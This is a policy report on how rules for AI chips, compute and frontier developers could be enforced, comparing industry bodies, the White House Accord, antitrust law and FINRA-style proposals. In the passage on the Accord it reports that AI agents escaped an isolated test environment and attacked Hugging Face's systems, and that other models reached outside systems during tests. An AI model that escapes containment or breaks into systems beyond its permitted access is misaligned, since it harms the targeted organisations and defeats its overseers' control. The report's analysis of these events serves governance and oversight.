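# Industry Standards and State Law in the Control of AI Chips and Computing Power

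## The AI supply chain and the tasks of enforcement

Enforcement, in the regulation of advanced AI, means making companies follow the rules that apply to them. These companies include those that train AI systems and, increasingly, those that supply the chips and computing power. Some of the rules are laws, such as a United States export control that requires a government licence to send certain AI chips to certain countries. Others are voluntary commitments, such as a promise to test a model before releasing it. Neither kind of rule has much effect unless somebody can detect breaches and penalise them. A government agency or a body set up by the companies can do this work, or the two can divide it.

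Much of the debate concerns compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, because compute is easier to control than data or software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make it so. Compute is detectable, since training a large model takes buildings full of equipment and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, since a seller or a government can deny someone chips. And it is quantifiable, since one can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

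These properties are stronger at some points in the supply chain than at others. Equipment makers sell machines to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Assemblers combine the chips with memory to make servers. Data centre owners install the servers and often rent them out, and AI developers train their models on them.

### From chipmaking machines to AI models

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and the smallest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. It has had this monopoly since the late 2010s, according to The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA*, and charges about US$200 million for a standard machine and US$400 million for the newest type. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking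 lithography tools examined*) and 17 in the third quarter of 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). A government register of each machine's location would have needed fewer than 50 new entries in 2025.

The rest of the equipment market is less concentrated. Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA follow ASML in the ranking of suppliers in TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. In older lithography, which uses deep ultraviolet light, ASML competes with Nikon, Canon and some Chinese firms. JPMorgan puts ASML's share of all lithography at 94%, according to The Business Times, while Tom's Hardware puts it at about 83%. Chipmakers can use the older machines to make more advanced chips than the machines' makers intended. The Chinese foundry SMIC has used them to make chips of the 7-nanometre generation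 by exposing the same layer several times, a method that can take 34 patterning steps where EUV takes nine. Control over EUV machines therefore makes advanced chips slower and more expensive to produce, but does not prevent their production. The concentration also does not extend to components, which ASML buys from 5,100 suppliers, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025.

TSMC of Taiwan took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports from the same research that the ten largest foundries together took 96.5%. These shares cover all chips, including those in televisions and cars, so they are only a rough guide to who makes AI chips.

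High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, comes from three companies. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of the market, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounded), according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Their positions are less secure than ASML's. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Over the same year, the Chinese firm CXMT went from 4% to 10% of the wider market for working memory, though Counterpoint Research does not yet list it as a seller of high-bandwidth memory.

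The earlier stages of the supply chain deal in physical goods, but chip designers deal partly in files. A company such as Nvidia sends a foundry a file that describes the circuit, gets finished chips back, and sells them. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) estimates that Nvidia has about 70% of the AI chip market. Five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. Its sales figures are estimates, and for most of them the upper bound is about twice the lower. More companies, including Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, are now designing their own chips. This adds designers but not foundries, because TSMC makes the custom chips for all three, as it does for Google and Amazon.

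Server assembly is spread across more companies. Foxconn of Taiwan is Nvidia's biggest server maker, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026), but Quanta, Wistron, Dell and Supermicro also build AI servers. After assembly, the chips move as ordinary freight, so smugglers can hide them and customs officers can seize them.

The American companies with the largest data centres, known as "hyperscalers", are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter, equivalent to some five million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the combined share of Chinese companies at just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes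 smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting is a service, so a customer can use chips in another country without any goods crossing a border for customs to inspect. The provider can, however, cut the customer off at any moment, which the seller of a chip normally cannot do.

All the hyperscalers except Meta are major cloud providers and rent out part of their compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure of all kinds in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). But newcomers can grow fast. CoreWeave, which specialises in AI chips, went from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion in quarterly revenue in two years, according to Synergy Research Group's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. A rule that binds only the three largest providers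 would miss such firms.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are at the end of the chain. According to Epoch AI, the developers with the most resources are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic own little hardware. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, and all five developers together probably used less than half. Rules for frontier developers therefore do not cover much of the world's AI compute, while regulating compute itself affects many customers who are not training frontier models.

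A developer produces a file of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Most developers of frontier models keep this file private and sell access to the model as a service, which they can withdraw. Once a developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, anyone with enough chips can run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with the one for nuclear material. Each item on the international control list for nuclear goods with both civil and military uses has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps of the AI chain have one to three companies. The 2026 figures support this for EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, and less clearly for servers and cloud services. Belfield states that the comparison assumes AI progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts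 of compute. If better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made large clusters of chips unnecessary, control over a few suppliers would matter less.

### The five tasks of enforcement

Enforcing a rule involves deciding whom it binds, writing it, finding out what happened, judging the case and imposing a sanction. These tasks need different powers, so a body that can do one of them well may be unable to do another.

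A private body can hold companies only to what they have agreed to, and a member can usually resign. A legislature can bind every company in its jurisdiction that meets the conditions set in law, with or without the company's consent. For AI developers, the condition is often a threshold of training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and it imposes extra duties on the providers of such models.

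Writing the rule takes technical knowledge, and companies often have more of it than governments do. Making the rule binding, or changing it later, takes either the members' consent or legislative authority. Revision is a practical problem in AI because the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, as Ansari notes, so a fixed threshold catches more models each year. The AI Act lets the EU change its threshold but contains no formula for adjusting it automatically. A private committee can often revise a standard faster, but the revision binds only those who have accepted the standard.

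An investigator needs access to records, staff and premises, which members of a private body can grant by contract. If a company refuses or never joined, the investigator needs compelled disclosure, which means a legal order to hand over documents, answer questions or open a building, with a penalty for refusing or lying. According to Ansari, the compute rules of the EU and the United States and the voluntary British scheme have all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them. Cloud providers hold useful evidence because they already record chip-hours, chip types and power draw to run their services and bill customers. But each provider has data only on its own customers, and none has data on a data centre that a developer runs for itself.

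Judging a case means applying the rule to the facts and reaching a decision that the parties must accept. Companies can agree in advance to arbitration, and courts in most countries will enforce the result. Without such an agreement, only a court or an agency with statutory authority can give a binding decision. It is hard to make a private tribunal independent in so small an industry, because a panel of frontier developers and their suppliers would have to judge a competitor, a customer or a company that rents compute to them. Google, for example, both competes with Anthropic and rents compute to it.

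Sanctions range from a published reprimand to prison. A private body can expel a member or collect a fine that the member accepted in its contract. Only a state can seize a company's goods, imprison its managers or fine it without its prior agreement. A government can also exclude a company from a market by refusing a licence, and Belfield proposes that governments allow only developers that submit to oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. A supplier without rivals can do something similar by declining to sell, since a foundry that ASML turns away cannot buy an EUV machine elsewhere. But ASML would lose revenue, and suppliers that jointly boycotted a customer might break competition law.

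Technology can do only part of this work. Ansari sorts 20 proposed hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, where enforcement means limiting what a chip can do. Monitoring and verification help establish what happened, and disabling a chip that has no valid licence is a kind of sanction. Someone still has to decide who needs the licence, on what terms, and whether a given company has lost the right to it.

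### Four ways to divide the work

A voluntary industry standard is a rule that companies or their associations write and that binds only those who agree to it. Phone charger makers, for example, follow the USB specification because their plugs have to fit other companies' sockets. A law can later make such a standard compulsory by referring to it, as the EU did when it required USB-C ports on new phones. In an industry-run safety regime, companies also check one another's compliance with safety rules, though no statute requires them to.

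A supervised self-regulatory body is also private, but a government agency can approve or overturn its acts. For example, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can bar American stockbrokers from the profession, subject to oversight by the federal securities regulator.

A soft code is a set of rules that states or experts agree on but that has no legal force until countries write it into their own law. For example, when a bank asks a new customer for a passport, it is obeying a national law that usually follows the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering.

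Under direct state law, a government writes the rule and its own officials enforce it, as when a city health inspector closes a restaurant with a dirty kitchen.

A government can take part in an arrangement without making it state law. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a public body, but it tests new models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to require testing. A developer that withdrew would break no law, so in that respect the institute is closer to a voluntary scheme than to a restaurant inspector.

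### Which government can act

In the United States, which level of government can regulate AI chips depends on the link in the supply chain. The federal government regulates exports. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, and Congress has delegated the administration of most export controls on civilian technology to the executive branch, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences. BIS sets the thresholds in its chip rules largely by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed. California could not run its own licensing system for chip exports, even though Nvidia has its headquarters there.

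US states can regulate AI developers under their general authority to protect the public and to regulate business within their borders. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs to the federal government, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. States have since passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a comparable law, the RAISE Act. Such laws can apply to a developer based elsewhere if it does business in the state, but a valid federal statute overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

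No government has the whole chain on its territory. The Netherlands decides on export licences for ASML's machines, and its restrictions already cover some deep ultraviolet models. TSMC's main factories are in Taiwan, two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and the largest chip designers and cloud providers are American. A country can write a complete set of rules for the developers in its own market, but to control the hardware, it must either get other governments to cooperate or claim jurisdiction over goods that foreign companies make.

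## What companies can enforce by agreement alone

A private body without statutory powers depends on its members' consent, but it still has several tools. It can publish standards and develop tests that all members run in the same way, so that their results are comparable. It can organise peer review, in which one company's staff examine another's work, as American nuclear operators began to do after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI tried peer review on a small scale in summer 2025, when they ran safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. A private body can also set conditions for membership, publicise a member's failings and, as a last resort, expel the member.

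### The Frontier Model Forum

The main association of frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the news list in the Forum's *Publications* shows no further members up to September 2026. According to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), Elon Musk's xAI is the only major frontier developer outside the Forum, though that count leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

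The Forum mostly produces advice. By September 2026, it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from measuring training compute to securing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little human supervision. One brief describes an emerging consensus on how capable in biology a model must be before it needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. A developer can compare its own threshold with the one in the brief, but the Forum's published membership conditions do not require the developer to adopt it.

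The Forum also helps to pay for shared tests. It manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund financed by its founding members and several philanthropists. One grant went to the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, some with images, on practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. A high score is a warning that a model could help someone carry out dangerous experiments. Developers, regulators and academics can use the test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

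In March 2025, the members agreed to share information about flaws in their models' safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Such an agreement needs little enforcement, because each member gains from what the others report. If one company discovers a phrasing that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules, the others can check their own models for the same weakness before an attacker finds it. A member could still use the others' warnings without reporting its own weaknesses, and the others might never find out.

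To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must publicly acknowledge the models' risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, support outside research, and have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release. It must also promise to fund the Forum for at least three years. These conditions include no procedure for removing a member that later abandons its safety reviews. The Forum would also struggle to investigate such a member, because its revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, has a budget of $1.3 billion, though it supervises more than 3,000 firms.

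Companies can also choose the association that suits them. In July 2026, Nvidia and 36 other organisations founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open-source security tools. The founders included Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as Raj noted in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want a stronger body of their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hope to launch it by early 2027. Its standards would cover testing models before release, reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays this account from The Information, but Stan's own outlet had not verified it. The companies modeled the body on FINRA, but FINRA's power comes from a law that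 requires brokers to join. They had first wanted federal oversight too, but planned to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They have not disclosed what the new body could do to a member that broke its standards.

### The White House Accord

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from OpenAI's isolated test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic later reported that its models had also reached other organisations' systems during tests. PYMNTS reports that some of the organisations targeted that summer never noticed.

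On 29 September, as calls for regulation grew, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. (Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" from that day.) Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. Amazon and Microsoft, the two largest cloud providers and both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

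Each company committed itself to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep the model from hacking into other systems.
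2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

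Of the five tasks of enforcement, the Accord deals most fully with finding out what happened. A committee of the company's own board judges cases, and no one is responsible for imposing sanctions. According to the National Law Review, the Accord contains no penalty, puts no agency in charge of supervision and creates no government certification. Companies do not have to publish the audits. The Accord also does not specify who counts as an independent auditor, what methods the auditor should use, or what a board committee must do about a serious finding. A company can therefore choose and pay its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest that licensing laws for auditors try to limit.

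Each company that signed the Accord arranges its own audit, and none has a right to see another's. According to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026), Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", which somewhat overstates what they signed. House Speaker Mike Johnson described it more modestly, as a statement of voluntary commitments that "sets forth expectations". Zuckerberg called it a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology.

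Basu (2026) was less impressed, summing up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Bill Gates had said the week before that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, had also criticised self-regulation, though both were speaking about the industry in general. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), sees a change of direction by the White House. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release, whereas the Accord leaves the examination to companies and the auditors they hire. The firm also points out that President Biden brokered voluntary safety commitments with similar companies in 2023.

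The National Law Review gives a more hopeful view of the Accord as a template for legislation. A law that required effective controls and independent tests but left the technical details open might stay useful longer than one that specified how to build a model. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

The administration and the companies have since set deadlines. On 3 December 2026, officials met the six signatories, and the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have had a board committee review their compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. These deadlines help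 outsiders spot delays, but do much less to help them judge the quality of the audits.

### Why weak sanctions fail

A company that looks only at costs and benefits will keep a rule only if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from the sanction, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule:

p × L > G

Here p is the chance of detection, L is the loss and G is the gain. The table applies this to a company that would gain 10 by skipping a safety test and has a one-in-two chance of getting caught.

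*Illustration with invented numbers*

| Sanction | Loss if caught (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Gain from the breach (G) | Better choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of membership in an association | 4 | 2 | 10 | Break the rule |
| Loss of a market | 100 | 50 | 10 | Keep the rule |

The threat of losing membership would not deter a breach even if the association caught every one, because the company would gain 10 and lose only 4. The threat of losing a market deters once the chance of detection exceeds one in ten. The Accord's internal teams and auditors may make detection much more likely, but the signatories set no penalty for what the auditors find.

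Anthropic's best-known safety promise gives some support to this reasoning. In 2023, the company pledged to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, and in February 2026 it removed the pledge. Thomas reports its explanation that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic changed its policy in public, so others could easily detect the change, but no outside body could penalise it. The company therefore mainly risked its reputation by dropping the pledge, while keeping it could have meant falling behind its rivals. Thomas writes that OpenAI, under the same pressure, cut the time it spent on pre-release safety tests.

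The case does not fit the formula perfectly, because Anthropic changed a rule it had written for itself rather than breaking one it had agreed on with others, and its managers may have had reasons besides competition. Still, its explanation suggests that the gain from abandoning a rule depends on what rivals do. A pause sets a developer back more when its competitors keep going. A rule that bound all of them would reduce that setback, although a company that cheated while the others paused could take the lead.

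One reasonable objection is that associations are not the only ones who can punish a company. Customers can leave, employees can resign and insurers can raise their prices. Trump made a version of this argument when he said of the signatories, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." In the illustration, the rule would hold only if damage to the company's reputation cost it more than 16, on top of the 4 it would lose with its membership. That is plausible for a company that sells to banks and hospitals, which might well drop a supplier whose agents had broken into a network.

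But customers can only react to what they know, and the signatories of the Accord may keep their audits secret. Customers also care most about harm to themselves, but a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from its developer.

Insurers have one advantage over customers because they can demand an inspection before they sell a policy. According to Thomas, cybersecurity insurers have recently persuaded many companies to take basic precautions, such as installing software updates promptly, but only after decades of failure. He doubts that insurers could do as much about catastrophic AI risk. Data on AI systems is often secret and soon out of date, which makes policies hard to price. Insurers also struggle to cover very large losses. The private insurers of American nuclear plants together offer policies of only $500 million,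 less than the cover on a single airliner, and the government provides further cover above that. The threat of lawsuits doesn't solve the problem either, because a developer that a catastrophe would bankrupt has little reason to worry about damages it couldn't pay.

### Antitrust limits on exclusion

Chip designers and cloud providers could agree to cut off any developer that broke the safety rules, which would hurt the developer far more than losing its membership of an association. The Accord does not commit Nvidia to do this, and in the United States such an agreement could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which can include group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone. A supplier acting alone has more freedom to choose its customers, so Nvidia could put safety conditions into its own sales terms.

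The Supreme Court applied the law on boycotts to a self-regulating industry in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Harold Silver ran two securities firms in Dallas that did not belong to the exchange but depended on private telephone lines to firms that did. The exchange ordered its members to cut the lines without giving Silver a reason or a hearing. The Court held that this collective refusal to deal violated the Sherman Act. Federal securities law required the exchange to regulate its members, and the Court accepted that this duty might justify some exclusions, but not one imposed without a fair procedure. An AI association would be in a weaker position than the exchange because it would have no statutory duty to regulate its members.

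In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member is automatically illegal only if the cooperative has market power or controls something its competitors cannot do without. Under this rule, the Frontier Model Forum could probably expel a member with little legal risk, since a developer can train and sell models without belonging to it. A sanction that cut a developer off from chips would be strong enough to deter, but it would also be much more likely to break the law.

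Writing standards also carries a legal risk, as *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) shows. The society publishes a boiler safety code that most US states had adopted into law. Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its dominant competitor was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted that part of the code. He helped draft an inquiry to the society, and the subcommittee's chairman drafted a reply implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The competitor's sales staff used the reply, on the society's letterhead, to discourage customers. The Court held the society itself liable, although it had not approved the scheme and had gained nothing from it. A standards body for frontier AI would face a similar risk, because many of the people qualified to write its tests work for companies whose competitors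 would have to pass them.

AI companies already face an antitrust lawsuit over safety. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay that called on the industry to slow the development of frontier models, and the heads of several rival companies publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (another name for xAI), claiming that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but object to the companies doing so together (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). It is doubtful that public praise for an essay amounts to an agreement, but Crowell & Moring warns that the Accord's promise to meet regularly and set standards may also raise antitrust concerns.

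Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suspected them of "moat-digging", or using regulation combined with an exemption to protect established companies from new competitors. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies have raised the same worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

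Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks an exemption is unnecessary because the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. His argument is persuasive for some kinds of cooperation. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and the Forum's exchange of warnings is much the same. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 policy does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, the capabilities of models or the timing of releases.

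New guidance from the agencies also would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Congress can limit such suits by statute, but its existing protections are partial. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, reduces the damages that a registered standards body might have to pay, but not those that the companies taking part in its work might owe. Stockbrokers have firmer protection. Congress wrote self-regulation into securities law, and Thomas argues that this is why FINRA can coordinate standards of conduct among rival firms without triggering antitrust liability.

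## Industry bodies given power by statute

A statute can make membership in an industry body a condition of doing business and let the body penalize members without their consent. Supervised self-regulatory bodies such as FINRA have both of these features, which the Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord lack. Congress has used this model for stockbroking, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Several proposals in 2026 would have extended it to AI, most of them based on FINRA.

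### How FINRA works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, has worked through self-regulatory bodies since 1934. One of these bodies, FINRA, oversees more than 3,200 brokerage firms. Congress did not generally require brokerage firms to join such a body until 1983, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Companies that want to list their shares can choose among exchanges with different rules, but Thomas explains that brokerage firms can register only with FINRA. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses its business.

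Fees from the industry cover FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, which is almost as large as the SEC's. The SEC sets conditions for FINRA's board, including that a majority of governors come from outside the industry. The board currently has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as record-keeping, staff supervision and customer protection. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it while the public comments. A major revision takes effect only after public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete from them.

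FINRA detects breaches by monitoring its members' operations, examining their books and investigating suspicious cases. Its rules oblige members to hand over records and answer questions, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. A voluntary association lacks this power to compel disclosure. If a firm and FINRA's staff cannot settle a case, a FINRA panel hears it and can fine the firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal first within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

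The SEC's role in industry self-regulation has grown. William O. Douglas, who chaired the agency in the late 1930s, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". Frazier (2026) explains in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that self-regulation left gaps, and that in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change the private bodies' rules, review their disciplinary decisions and enforce the law directly. Anyone who copies FINRA today is therefore copying a body under much closer government control than its founders intended.

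### Federal restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026, the White House still opposed a general AI regulator. In its legislative framework, it asked Congress to leave AI to the agencies that already regulate each sector (Gold, 2026, *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*). Officials became more worried after Anthropic released Mythos, a model that is strong at cyberattack and defence.

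In May, President Trump dropped a planned executive order on extended government review of new models after a last-minute call from his adviser David Sacks. He later signed a slimmer version (Hindustan Times, *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*). The June order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*).

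That month, the Commerce Department also imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI significantly changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered the measures excessive for the safety problems officials had found, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*. Informal negotiations had ended both sets of restrictions by the end of July.

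The episode shows that the federal government can stop a release without a new AI statute. But executives complained that the interventions were ad hoc, and some came to prefer a permanent body with known rules.

### The proposals of 2026

Thomas had proposed such a body in April, before these restrictions. Google adopted the idea in June under the name "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, and its paper links to his article. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan for a standards body on 14 July. Three days later, news broke of a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. At the end of the month, Thomas revised his design in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) and filled in many details that the others had left open.

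Several of the designs draw on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing group. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops standards but does not regulate.

| Proposal | Members | Supervisor | Board | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, April | Companies above set levels of compute, revenue or research spending | A new agency with expertise from CAISI | One seat for each member, plus independent directors | Fees from AI developers |
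| Google, June | Developers of frontier models, with 10<sup>26</sup> training operations as a first criterion | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Independent directors and industry representatives | Industry |
| Hassabis, July | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | The federal government | Independent technical experts | Industry |
| Bessent, July | No public details | The SEC | No public details | Unclear |
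| Thomas, late July | Anyone who maintains a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> or more training operations | A new regulator built around CAISI within Commerce | Independent governors, with two or three seats more than the industry | A levy on compute providers |

The membership threshold decides who bears the costs and who votes on the rules. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) uses 10<sup>26</sup> only as a placeholder, which NIST or the new body itself would soon replace with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Thomas also wants a capability test eventually, but only the supervisor would write it, because established companies could otherwise set the threshold to suit themselves. The supervisor could also designate, case by case, companies that had arranged their affairs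 to stay below the threshold.

Thomas disagrees with the Bessent plan on the choice of supervisor. The SEC has more experience than any other agency in overseeing self-regulatory bodies, but it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. He would therefore split CAISI, so that the staff who test models before release would form the core of the new regulator, while work on standards and international coordination would stay at NIST.

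The proposals also differ on what the body would check. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The review would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Hassabis also wants the body to be able to slow the industry if necessary. Google would start by checking developers' procedures. Each developer would publish a safety framework, have an outside auditor check every year whether it had followed it, and confirm its compliance before releasing a materially new model. The body would receive the audit reports in confidence, and only after the company had had a chance to address the findings. Audits of the models themselves would come later, once good standards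 exist.

Thomas's examiners would look at the whole life of a model, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. Developers could not use a new model, even internally, until it had passed safety tests. A check just before public release would have come too late to stop the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, because they escaped from a test environment.

### The levy and the ban on uncertified foreign models

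In April, Thomas wanted AI developers to pay for the body directly. In July, he instead proposed a levy on compute providers, which they would pass on to their customers. Everyone who runs AI on American infrastructure would contribute, including users of foreign models and models with published weights. No single developer could threaten to withhold a large share of the budget. The body would set its budget with the supervisor's approval, and the statute would fix a minimum and maximum for the levy as a percentage of spending on compute.

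Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer is paid roughly $1 million a year, so a staff of 200 would cost the body $200 million a year, more than 60 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025. The levy would still leave the large companies with some influence, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft would pay much of it as cloud providers and could also be members as developers. Congress would also have to decide whether a developer that runs its own data centre counts as a compute provider.

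Foreign developers would have to follow the body's rules without a vote or a board seat. Thomas's reasons are that their staff could not get the security clearances for sensitive tests, and that Congress would not let a Chinese company help write rules for the American market. Since an American body has little power over a developer in Beijing, his statute would bar cloud hosts, resellers and other deployers from providing access to a foreign model unless the body had certified the version offered in the United States.

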